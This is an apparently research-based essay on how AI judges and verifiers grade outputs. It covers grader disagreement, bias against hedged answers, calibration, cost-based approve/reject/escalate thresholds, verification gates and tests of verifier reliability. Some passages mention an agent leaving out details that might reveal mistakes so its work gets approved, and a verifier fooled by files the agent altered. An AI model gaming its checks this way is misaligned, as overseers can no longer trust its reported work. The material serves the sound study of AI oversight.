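Two graders with the same instructions mostly disagree about unclear answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade millions of short answers. The grader's options included "partially", for a correct answer that was more general or more specific than the reference, and "other", for a refusal or an answer it couldn't check. In early tests, adding "partially" made the grading more stable.

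As a check on Gemini's grading, GPT-5 regraded 4,160 responses. The two graders agreed on 98.2% and disagreed on about 75. Most of the disagreements were over answers that Gemini had labelled "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 had labelled correct or incorrect. For example, one question asked whose activities the FBI had tried to undermine by placing an agent in a local Black Panther group. The reference answer was the group's leader, Fred Hampton, but a model answered "The Black Panther Party". Gemini labelled this "partially" and GPT-5 labelled it "incorrect". Another question asked what a church's compound wall is called. The reference answer was "Elephant Wall", but another model answered "Perimeter Wall". GPT-5 labelled this "incorrect", while Gemini labelled it "other" because the wall is a perimeter wall.

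Calderon and colleagues thought Gemini's label was better in most of the disagreements they read, but they had refined the prompt on Gemini. Gemini also made mistakes. It gave only partial credit for "Akshardham", although the instructions allowed an answer to drop a modifier such as "Swaminarayan" from the full name. When a model answered a question about a music album with "Sure", Gemini marked the answer "incorrect" instead of "other".

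They left "partially" and "other" out of their main scores because any weight for them would be subjective. This choice hardly affects the strongest models' scores. One measure is the share of facts that a model can reproduce when it sees the text leading up to them. For Gemini 3 Pro, this share was 98.1% without partial answers and 98.2% when each partial answer counted as slightly more than half right. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 42.9% to 48.3%. Weak models give more vague and partial answers, so their scores depend most on how those answers are counted.

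Graders also disagree with people about how specific an answer has to be. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o judged whether answers about fire-safety law were factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with an official reply. It failed some answers that human raters accepted, which were consistent with the reply but less specific. It also tended to fail answers that were more detailed than the official reply when that reply was short. But it passed some generic answers that the raters rejected, which left out a necessary entity such as the Ministry of National Defense. A word like "sufficiently" doesn't define how much detail is required, and GPT-4o's standard often differed from the raters'.

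Adding a category can make a rubric fairer but reduce agreement. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which models received reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each part separately. To check the judge, Mohammadi labelled ten responses (30 parts) without seeing its verdicts, and the two agreed on 28 parts. In both disagreements, the model had answered from the material but added a claim that the material didn't support. The rubric had no verdict for that, so Mohammadi created one.

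On the next ten responses, agreement fell to 18 of 30. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, fell from 0.89 to 0.45. Mohammadi reread the 12 disagreements and found that five were his own labelling errors, three were added claims that the judge had missed, and four were borderline. He then added rules for borderline cases. For example, advice does not count as a claim unless it states a fact, but changing "may" to "will" does. On a third sample, agreement was still only 20 of 30.

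These samples are tiny, and one person wrote the rubric, labelled the answers and decided who had been right. The responses also differed between samples, so the new verdict may not explain the whole drop; four of Mohammadi's own errors concerned refusals. But most disagreements in the third round were about the new verdict, and they involved small changes in how strongly a claim was stated. Both the judge and the human found it difficult to decide, for example, whether a flat "no" to the user's question added a claim when the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots.

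Using a different judge can change a study's result. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded the same responses, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 25% to 56% for one model and from 26% to 41% for the other. By the first judge's grades, one model handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than the other. By Claude Sonnet 5.5's grades, the other model was ahead by 2 points, which is well within the margin of error.

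### Judges that mark down doubt

Under SimpleQA's rules, a hedge shouldn't affect whether an answer is graded as correct, but in 2024 hedges did affect most judges' grades. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test made of answers whose correctness people had already labelled. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to express doubt, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", or confidence, and human annotators checked the results. Five judges then graded the original and rewritten answers against a reference answer.

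The table shows the results for 844 correct and 156 wrong answers by GPT-4. The criterion, c, is calculated from the published rates, and a positive value means the verifier leans towards rejecting answers.

| Judge | Correct answers approved, plain → hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain → hedged | c, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% | −0.86 → +0.60 |
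| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% | −0.58 → −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% | +0.06 → +0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 91.7% → 88.5% | +0.14 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% | −0.27 → +0.29 |

Hedging made four of the five judges stricter and GPT-4 Turbo slightly more lenient. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o went from leaning towards approval to leaning towards rejection, and they also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d' fell by about 0.5 for each). The effect was smaller on answers from a second system, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where GPT-4o's approval of correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. Expressions of confidence also lowered approval a little for most judges.

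Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", come close to a refusal, so a judge could have reason to reject answers that contain them. But human graders were about as accurate on hedged answers as on plain or confident ones. Nine people graded 100 answers, three people for each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain version, 87.3% on the confident one and 87.0% on the hedged one.

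Hedging had an even larger effect when a judge chose between two answers. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after expressions of doubt were added to the stronger model's answers. This result is harder to call an error, because a reader could reasonably prefer the answer without the hedge if both are right.

These judges are now very old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones. The effect was mostly smaller in larger models, which is some reason to expect less of it today, but GPT-4o was among the most affected judges when it graded single answers. A developer can easily test a judge by adding a hedge to answers it has already graded and counting how many verdicts change. Explicit rules in the prompt, like those of *SimpleQA Verified*, should help, although the prompts that the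 EMBER researchers tried only reduced the problem.

### Whether the claim is true and whether the confidence fits

A judge that marks down a hedged correct answer may be confusing whether the claim is true with whether the model expressed the right amount of confidence in it. A reference answer is enough to check whether a single claim is true, but checking the model's confidence usually takes many answers. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean a chance of about 75%, and a model uses it for 100 answers. If 75 of them are correct, the hedges were apt, even though 25 of the claims were false. If all 100 are correct, the model was too cautious.

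The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If 60 of those 100 "probably" answers are correct, the difference for that group is 15 points. If the model also gives 100 answers without hedging, which count as 100% confident, and 80 are correct, the difference for that group is 20 points and the ECE is 17.5 points.

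Confidence is easy to compare with accuracy when a model states it as a percentage. When Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence percentage, answers with higher percentages were more often correct, but all the models overstated their confidence. Hedges in ordinary language must first be converted to numbers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of hedged sentences on a scale from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict them. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with the best prompt they tried.

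Ordinary hedges are probably harder to score than this suggests. Tao and colleagues began with 10,000 sentences, discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Their test therefore left out many of the sentences that people read in different ways.

GPT-5 mini had an expected calibration error of 48 points on SimpleQA when its hedges were converted to numbers. Telling it to hedge when it was uncertain reduced this to 34 points. The instruction also made the hedges more informative. The chance that a random correct answer carried more confidence than a random wrong one rose from 76% to 81%, with refusals counted as zero confidence. A grader that only records whether each claim is true would miss this improvement, and one that penalizes expressions of doubt could count it as a decline.

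## Which verdict to give when the verifier cannot tell

A clear answer can still leave a verifier in doubt. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, and the verifier can read the new code but can't run it. The code looks reasonable, but nothing shows that the bug is gone. A designer can choose among five policies for such cases:

- approve unless the verifier can show an error;
- reject unless the verifier can show that the output is correct;
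- abstain, which records that the verifier reached no verdict;
- ask for more evidence, such as a test run, and then decide;
- escalate the case to a stronger model or a person.

An abstention means that the verifier could not tell whether the output was correct, whereas SimpleQA's "not attempted" is a grade for an answer that commits to nothing. The system still needs a rule for what to do with the output after an abstention. If it ships everything that the verifier hasn't rejected, abstaining has the same effect as approving.

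Some systems approve by default without anyone having considered whether they should. For example, the coffee brand's quality check passed conversations in which the model had noted a suspected bug.

### Four reasons for doubt

No single default suits every case, because a verifier can be unable to tell for quite different reasons.

| Reason | Example | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the output | A proof looks right, but one step is hard to follow | Compare the probability that it is correct with a threshold based on costs |
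| Missing evidence | The verifier can't see the test results | Get the evidence, or abstain if that is impossible |
| Conflicting evidence | Two reliable sources disagree about a claim | Record the conflict and escalate |
| Technical failure | The verifier crashed or its verdict is unreadable | Retry, then record a failure |

A verdict of "unclear" can mean that evidence is missing or that it conflicts, and the two problems need different remedies. Xu (2026) argues in *Cherry-pick Override* that a system can often fix missing evidence by searching further, but that more searching doesn't remove a conflict in the evidence the judge already has.

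A technical failure may have nothing to do with the output's quality, but how the tester counts it can noticeably change the score. Suppose a judge approves 900 of 1,000 outputs, rejects 50 and returns nothing usable for the other 50. The pass rate is 95% if failures count as approvals, 90% if they count as rejections, and 94.7% if the tester drops them. Dropping them is safe only if failures are unrelated to correctness, and they may not be, because a judge might refuse to read harmful outputs or run out of space on long ones.

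Testers also need a rule for retries, because otherwise they could keep asking until the judge gave a convenient answer. Xu retried a request at most once, and only after a connection error, never because a verdict was unreadable or unwelcome. In one part of the study, 21 of 1,140 requests needed a retry, and all 21 then succeeded.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows why abstentions and failed calls should be counted separately. Most of the language models' abstentions came from one set of chatbot conversations, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, error recovery. The judges also tended to abstain on the same items. This suggests a problem with the criterion, perhaps because a conversation without errors has no recovery to assess. A combined count could have hidden this pattern.

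### Turning costs into a threshold

For doubt about the output itself, the best verdict depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the output is correct, given everything the verifier knows. Let A be the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Then

expected cost of approving = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of rejecting = p × R

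Approving is cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R)

If a false approval and a false rejection are equally bad, the verifier should approve anything that is more likely correct than not. If a false approval is nine times as bad, it should approve only what is more than 90% likely to be correct. Approving by default is therefore the same rule as rejecting by default, with a lower threshold.

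The base rate affects p. In the earlier batch, 925 of 1,000 outputs were correct, so an output the verifier hasn't read has a p of 92.5%. At a threshold of 90%, a verifier following the rule would approve it without reading it.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to decide. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes it, the system should abstain when the expected cost of its best decision is higher than the cost of abstaining. For a verifier that can escalate at a cost of E per case, this gives two thresholds:

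- approve if p is above 1 − E / A;
- reject if p is below E / R;
- escalate if p is in between.

E has to include the reviewer's time and the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If A is 9, R is 1 and E is 0.5, the verifier should approve when p is above about 94%, reject when it is below 50% and escalate everything in between. The table gives the expected cost of each choice at four values of p.

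| p | Approve | Reject | Escalate | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Approve |
| 92% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 70% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 20% | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Reject |

Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 outputs, 500 have a 98% chance of being correct, 200 have a 92% chance, 200 have 70% and 100 have 20%. The expected loss is 1,494 if the verifier approves everything and 834 if it rejects everything. If it can only approve or reject, it does best by approving only outputs above the 90% threshold, which reduces the loss to 394. Escalation reduces it further to 310, but a reviewer has to look at 400 outputs.

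Escalation is never worthwhile if the review itself counts as a loss of more than 0.9. When p is 90%, approving and rejecting both have an expected loss of 0.9, and at any other p one of them has a lower expected loss. In general, the limit is AR / (A + R).

The verifier can use the same arithmetic to decide when to ask for more evidence. Suppose an output has a p of 70%, and a test costs 0.1 to run, passes every correct output and catches 90% of wrong ones. An output that passes is then about 96% likely to be correct, so the verifier can approve it. The expected cost is 0.1 for the test plus 0.3 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.27 for the errors it misses. The total is 0.37, which is less than the 0.5 cost of sending the output straight to a reviewer.

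### When the verifier's probabilities are wrong

These rules depend on calibrated probabilities. If only 85% of the outputs with a stated p of 96% are correct, the rule leads to approval, the worst of the three options, with an average loss of 1.35 per output, compared with 0.85 for rejecting and 0.5 for escalating. An error of the same size in the middle of the scale can be harmless. For example, an output with a stated p of 70% and a true p of 59% goes to a reviewer either way.

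Overconfidence matters most when false approvals are seriously harmful, because the approval threshold is then close to 100% and a small overestimate is enough to cross it. *SCOPE*, a paper on choosing which of AI judges' verdicts to trust, describes the judges as often highly confident when they are wrong.

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a developer can correct for it. If people label a few hundred outputs and find that "96%" really means 85%, the developer can convert the judge's numbers before applying the rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. For a verifier, this would mean using labelled data to tune the approval and rejection cut-offs separately, instead of calculating them from the formula. But if wrong outputs get confidence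 as high as correct ones, no cut-off can separate them.

It can also be hard to get a meaningful probability from a judge. Xu examined the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b gave to its verdict words in 279 responses. The chosen word never had a probability below 99.998%, even though the model was often wrong. The judge had to write its reasoning first, so the verdict was already decided by the time it reached the verdict word. Verdict-word probabilities are more likely to be useful for judges that answer immediately, such as the yes-or-no judge that Ahmad and colleagues studied.

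### Judges that choose a side anyway

A judge given the option to abstain may not use it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear whether automated judges can recognise when they lack a sufficient basis for a verdict and abstain. *Cherry-pick Override* tests this directly in fact-checking.

Xu gave each judge a claim, a set of evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough information. The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by annotators. According to its labels, the evidence was conflicting for 150 claims and insufficient for 35, and the other 100 were clearly supported or refuted. The judges didn't have to search for evidence, so they couldn't have failed to find one side of it.

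One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with 96% average confidence, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

The main prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict, with four conditions for using it, an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and three examples that all ended in "conflicting". Xu also tried a plain version with only a short definition of each verdict. The table shows how often four newer judges answered "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was neither.

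| Judge | Conflicting evidence, main prompt | Conflicting evidence, plain prompt | Insufficient evidence, main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The main prompt prevented many of these errors. The judges also called fewer one-sided claims conflicting than they did with the plain prompt. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the definition and the instruction not to choose a side produced nearly all of the improvement. Removing the examples and the list of conditions made little difference to these two judges, but it raised the error rate of gpt-oss-120b to 61.7% and of Mistral Small 4 to 46.7%.

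On a second set of claims, which paired supporting and refuting sentences from Wikipedia, the judges chose a side on 24% to 38% of the conflicting cases. Gpt-oss-120b, the worst judge on AVeriTeC, was the best on this set. Three of the four judges chose a side more often when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted, so conflict isn't the only thing that leads them to do so. However, the figures for insufficient evidence come from just 35 claims in one set and 50 in the other.

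To find out whether the judges had overlooked the conflict, Xu asked them in a new conversation only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judges had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

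The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance. They recognised the conflict in only slightly more than half of the cases they had labelled conflicting themselves, so their answers to the new question weren't reliable enough to use.

The direct question could have drawn attention to a conflict that the judge hadn't considered while choosing its verdict. A further test partly addresses this by having each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, then give its verdict with the list in view. When GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on a conflicting claim, its list contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33.

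Writing the lists helped three of the four judges, but not always by making them better at telling conflicting claims from one-sided ones. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Gpt-oss-120b improved by 9 percentage points without calling more one-sided claims conflicting, while Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change.

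The panel of older models was almost as confident when it wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim (90% on average) as when it chose a side correctly (93%), so a confidence threshold removed correct verdicts along with errors. Requiring 90% confidence cut the error rate on the 150 conflicting claims from 18.7% (28 claims) to 10.7%, but it also reduced the share of one-sided claims that the panel got right from 78% to 65%. The panel's confidence was well calibrated on one-sided claims, so good calibration on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee useful confidence on conflicting ones.

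The study's main weakness is its ground truth. In a trial, two people independently labelled 20 of the claims. One marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no claim in common. The full human review never took place. Some of the judges' supposed errors may therefore be defensible. A judge can quote a passage on each side and still reasonably decide that one of them hardly matters, as some readers might with the face masks.

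These errors aren't necessarily false approvals either, because the wrong verdict can be "refuted". Some judges have the opposite fault and say too often that they can't tell. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested other models on 300 AVeriTeC claims whose evidence was mixed with unrelated passages. Only 45 of the claims had the label "not enough information", but Qwen 3.5 27B gave that verdict to 151. It was right on 156 claims overall, compared with 186 for the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, which gave that verdict less often.

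Adding verdicts to a rubric is still worthwhile. When Xu offered the older panel no "conflicting" option, it chose a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims. But a developer has to measure how often a judge uses each verdict and whether it does so in the right cases.

### Gates that need proof for both verdicts

Instead of relying on a judge to abstain, a developer can have ordinary code decide when the evidence is sufficient. *FinVerify* is a design of this kind for financial answers. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, use a language model to identify the figures behind an answer, with their periods, units and sources. Code then discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence and runs the checks that apply, such as whether the figures come from comparable periods and whether the formula is right. The final gate has three outcomes:

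- accept if every applicable check passes;
- reject if any of them proves a violation;
- abstain if nothing is proved wrong but a necessary check can't finish, or if no check applies.

One answer put Texas Instruments' total current assets at $8,946 million. The figures were in the filing and the addition was right, so most checks passed. But the company's formula for the total also included $4,804 million of inventory, which brings it to $13,750 million. That contradiction was enough to reject the answer, regardless of the other checks.

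Guan and colleagues compared the gate with an ordinary AI judge, both using Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column applies the penalties from the earlier example to the published counts: 9 for each wrong answer approved, 1 for each correct answer rejected and 0.5 for each abstention. It assumes that a person then resolves each abstention correctly.

| Test set | Verifier | Correct approved | Wrong approved | Wrong rejected | Correct rejected | Abstained | Cost |
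|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 135 | 65 | 67 | 287.5 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | AI judge | 155 | 120 | 69 | 12 | 1 | 1,092.5 |
| FinQA | FinVerify | 397 | 49 | 25 | 46 | 83 | 528.5 |
| FinQA | AI judge | 150 | 26 | 67 | 333 | 24 | 579 |
| XBRLFiling | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 94 | 17 | 4 | 28 |
| XBRLFiling | AI judge | 254 | 4 | 92 | 247 | 3 | 284.5 |

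FinVerify costs less than the judge on all three sets. But sending every answer to a person would cost 178.5 on Agent Finance Reasoning and 300 on each of the others, so at these costs FinVerify is worth using only on XBRLFiling. On Agent Finance Reasoning, 76.7% of the answers it accepts are correct, below the 94% that the cost rule requires. If both kinds of error cost 1, FinVerify would be the best choice on that set, with a cost of 119.5 compared with 132.5 for the judge.

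XBRLFiling suits the gate because companies file their figures and formulas in a form that a program can read. FinVerify could look these up but the judge could not, so part of FinVerify's advantage comes from better evidence. On FinQA, which provides only a passage and a table, FinVerify rejected 25 of the wrong answers and approved 49.

Whether the AI judge approved or rejected too much also depended on the task. On Agent Finance Reasoning, where it read long records of agents' work, it approved 63% of the wrong answers. On FinQA, it rejected most answers, approving 31% of the correct ones and 28% of the wrong ones, which is barely better than chance.

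"Prove" is too strong a word for FinVerify's rejections, since 65 of its 200 rejections on Agent Finance Reasoning were mistaken. The code can apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the language model has assigned a figure to the wrong year or misunderstood the question.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* has a finer scale. In this system, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn a task into a list of requirements, propose a check for each, run the checks and review the results. The model that writes the requirements never sees the agent's own account of its work, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal. Code then combines the results into one of five statuses:

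- verified: every check held on conclusive evidence, including at least one check of the files the agent delivered;
- supported: every check held, but some of the evidence was limited, such as a careful reading of code that the verifier couldn't run;
- partial: the checks that could run held, but at least one could not run;
- unverified: a check failed to finish, or the only evidence was the record of the agent's actions;
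- refuted: conclusive evidence showed that the work breaks a mandatory requirement.

A crash, a timeout or an unreadable reply counts as neither a pass nor a refutation. This separates "nobody could check it" from "it is wrong", which a pass-or-fail verdict can't do.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 where some of five attempts had passed and others had failed. The system ranked a correct attempt first on 30 tasks, while a judge that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to score the written records did so on 24. The comparison is somewhat generous because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct, and a scale with so few levels is likely to produce ties.

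The statuses can't fix the problems behind the six failures. In two, the system verified wrong work because it compared the result with files the agent had changed. In another two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, and every attempt ended up unverified. In the last two, it read the task too literally and refuted the only correct attempt. One of those attempts imported `sys`, a standard Python module that wasn't among the three the task named.

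GPT-5.6 Luna also accepted missing evidence as proof of error. One task required a particular version of a software package, and part of the record of a correct attempt was corrupted. Luna found no output showing the version number and refuted the attempt. When GPT-5.6 Terra took over all the roles, it pointed out that a missing line doesn't prove the version was wrong, sent the check back for revision and verified the work from other evidence.

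A prompt can express a similar policy with far fewer resources. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) has a judge mark each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. The judge must cite concrete support for "satisfied" or a concrete counterexample for "violated", and it answers "unknown" when the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Code then replaces any verdict that lacks a valid citation with "unknown". If three or more judgments on essential requirements are unresolved, the system writes new candidate answers.

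The complete method beat a simpler selection method in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. No test isolated the effect of the "unknown" label. One weakness of the design is that it treats unreadable output as "unknown", which mixes technical failures with missing evidence. Another is that it measures doubt from the probability of a verdict letter that comes after a written reason, and Xu found such probabilities uninformative in a different model.

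### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Escalation can save money as well as prevent errors, if a cheap judge handles the easy cases. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a chain of judges that passes a case to a stronger model only when the weaker one isn't confident enough. The user sets a target for agreement with people, and the method guarantees that the verdicts it accepts will meet that target. On part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the chain guaranteed more than 80% while still giving a verdict on almost 80% of the cases. Its judges included models much cheaper than GPT-4, such as Mistral-7B.

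The guarantee comes from statistical tests. In outline, a developer compares a judge's verdicts with human ones on a sample and looks for a confidence cut-off above which the two agree often enough. If people agree with 270 of 300 verdicts above the cut-off, the true rate of agreement there is very likely above 80% for future cases that resemble the sample. *Trust or Escalate* also introduces Simulated Annotators, a way of estimating confidence that improves calibration and so lets the chain decide more cases.

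The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences between two answers, which isn't the same as correctness. It is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so a judge could meet the target while being confidently wrong about one kind of case, such as claims with conflicting evidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that the method also assumes the risk of disagreement falls steadily as the judge's confidence rises, which may not hold in practice. The paper instead trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

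Escalation also requires a second judge that is better on the cases it receives. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a chain that starts with JEV, an inexpensive commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. JEV fell behind mostly on items where the judge has to work out the right answer itself. On 69 disputed items from a test called JudgeBench, human reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. A stronger model can correct a cheaper judge on such items, but only if the cheaper judge reports low enough confidence to escalate them. If the first judge makes 100 errors and reports high confidence on 40 of them, even a perfect second judge will not correct those 40, because it never receives them.

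The second judge may be unable to decide either, and the default verdict for that case can matter a great deal. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure called a Tribunal, in which models propose findings for and against a claim, another model audits them, and code derives the verdict or abstains. With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, the Tribunal abstained on 132 of the 300 claims, and a single judge running on the same model had been right on 63 of those. Counting each abstention as "not enough information" gave 164 correct verdicts across all 300 claims, while using the single judge's verdict instead gave 195 from the same Tribunal runs.

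The Tribunal also overturned seven correct verdicts. Taking the majority of five answers from the single judge did about as well, with 196 right at a similar cost, so a more elaborate second stage isn't necessarily better. The Tribunal's strict rules also didn't always stop it from deciding without support. With the relevant evidence removed, the single judges and Tribunals still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims, though some of these verdicts may have come from the models' own knowledge or from a loosely related passage.

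### Whether to reject by default

The best argument for rejecting an output unless it is shown to be correct is that finding no error is often weak evidence of correctness. In the earlier example of a verifier that couldn't detect most errors, only 62.5% of the outputs that looked correct were correct. That rate is high enough for approving a film recommendation but not a bank transfer.

Rejecting by default also puts the burden of proof on whoever can most easily meet it. A coding agent can run its tests and attach the results, while a verifier that sees only the code has to guess whether it works. If unclear work passes, the agent has no reason to supply evidence, and it may even improve its chances of approval by leaving out details that could reveal a mistake.

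Strict verifiers, however, reject a lot of correct work. FinVerify rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers on Agent Finance Reasoning. If 90 of an agent's 100 programs were correct, a reviewer as strict as GPT-4o was on HumanEval with Jin and Chen's fullest prompt would send back about 66 of the correct ones and at most 10 incorrect ones.

Each of those 66 programs would then go through a needless repair, which takes time and can introduce a bug. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's experiments, all five of one model's first programs for a problem were correct, but the system returned a wrong one. Still, sending work back can be worthwhile overall. Sun and colleagues tested a verifier that checked an agent's work during each task and could send it back up to three times. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it, trying each task once in each condition. With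 the verifier, it solved 16 tasks that it had failed alone, but failed 6 that it had solved alone. The runs with the verifier took about ten times as long.

Frequent false alarms can make human reviewers less careful too. Suppose a verifier checks the batch of 925 correct and 75 wrong outputs and sends a person everything it doesn't approve. If it holds back 20% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, the person receives 245 outputs, 60 of them wrong. If a stricter setting holds back 40% of the correct outputs and 92% of the wrong ones, the person receives 439 outputs, 69 of them wrong.

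The stricter setting holds back nine more errors, but it gives the reviewer almost twice as many cases to read, and a smaller share of them contain errors. A reviewer who catches 95% of the errors in the short queue finds 57, and would have to catch 83% of those in the long queue to find as many. None of these studies measured how far reviewers' attention falls, but participants in the fake-ID experiment became more willing to accept an ID when fakes were rare.

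Rejecting by default therefore makes most sense when a false approval would cause serious harm or be hard to undo, and a repair takes little work. Even then, the system should record whether the verifier found an error or found no proof of correctness. Otherwise, an agent whose tests were never run may be told only that its code failed, and may rewrite working code instead of running the tests.

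## How to test a verifier

The rules for doubtful cases depend on how often a verifier errs, which a developer can learn only by testing it. A verifier is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it checks the same output again, and valid if its verdict is right. Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no ground truth, but it proves little on its own. A verifier that approves everything is perfectly consistent, even when the prompt is reworded, but it never catches an error.

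Some real judges are also consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Yet on one benchmark it favored one of the two positions, choosing the answer there in about 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. On a harder benchmark with objectively right answers, it came third from last.

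*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) uses statistics from psychological testing to measure how consistent a judge is. These statistics treat repeated verdicts like the questions on one exam and test whether they all measure the same thing. A judge that makes the same mistakes on every run scores well.

### Statistics that need no labels

In September 2026, Zhu examined three statistics from educational testing that developers can calculate from a judge's verdicts alone. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were constructed so that the right verdict on every item was known.

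One of the statistics, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rank the answers in the same order. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Anyone who took 0.52 for the judge's reliability would have given a perfect grader the same mark. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely. (The near-perfect match was partly luck. Scattered errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered in the same answers, which raised it again.)

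The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, do not measure the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. Across four possible pass marks, the judge made the right decision for 90% to 96% of the answers, but its dependability index was 0.52 to 0.74 and its Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.88. A grader that made no errors would have scored 0.54 to 0.68 on the index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. Livingston–Lewis accuracy counts the choice of checklist items as a source of error, so it can help estimate whether an answer that passed would still pass with a different checklist.

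Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts too. If the two values are close, the statistic mostly reflects the answers and the checklist. The study covers only one judge, but the argument applies to any model, because one judge with one prompt provides no variation for estimating the judge's own contribution. Learning about the judge requires correct labels or, to test its sensitivity to wording, several versions of its instructions.

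### How many wrong outputs a test needs

A test of validity starts with outputs that people have labelled correct or wrong. The number of wrong ones determines how precisely the test can measure the true negative rate (TNR). If the set contains n wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(TNR × (1 − TNR) / n) on either side of the estimate. For a margin of five percentage points, this gives

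n = 1.96² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / 0.05²

| True TNR | Wrong outputs needed | Outputs to label if 50% are correct | Outputs to label if 92.5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 770 | about 5,130 |
| 25% or 75% | 289 | 578 | about 3,850 |
| 90% | 139 | 278 | about 1,850 |

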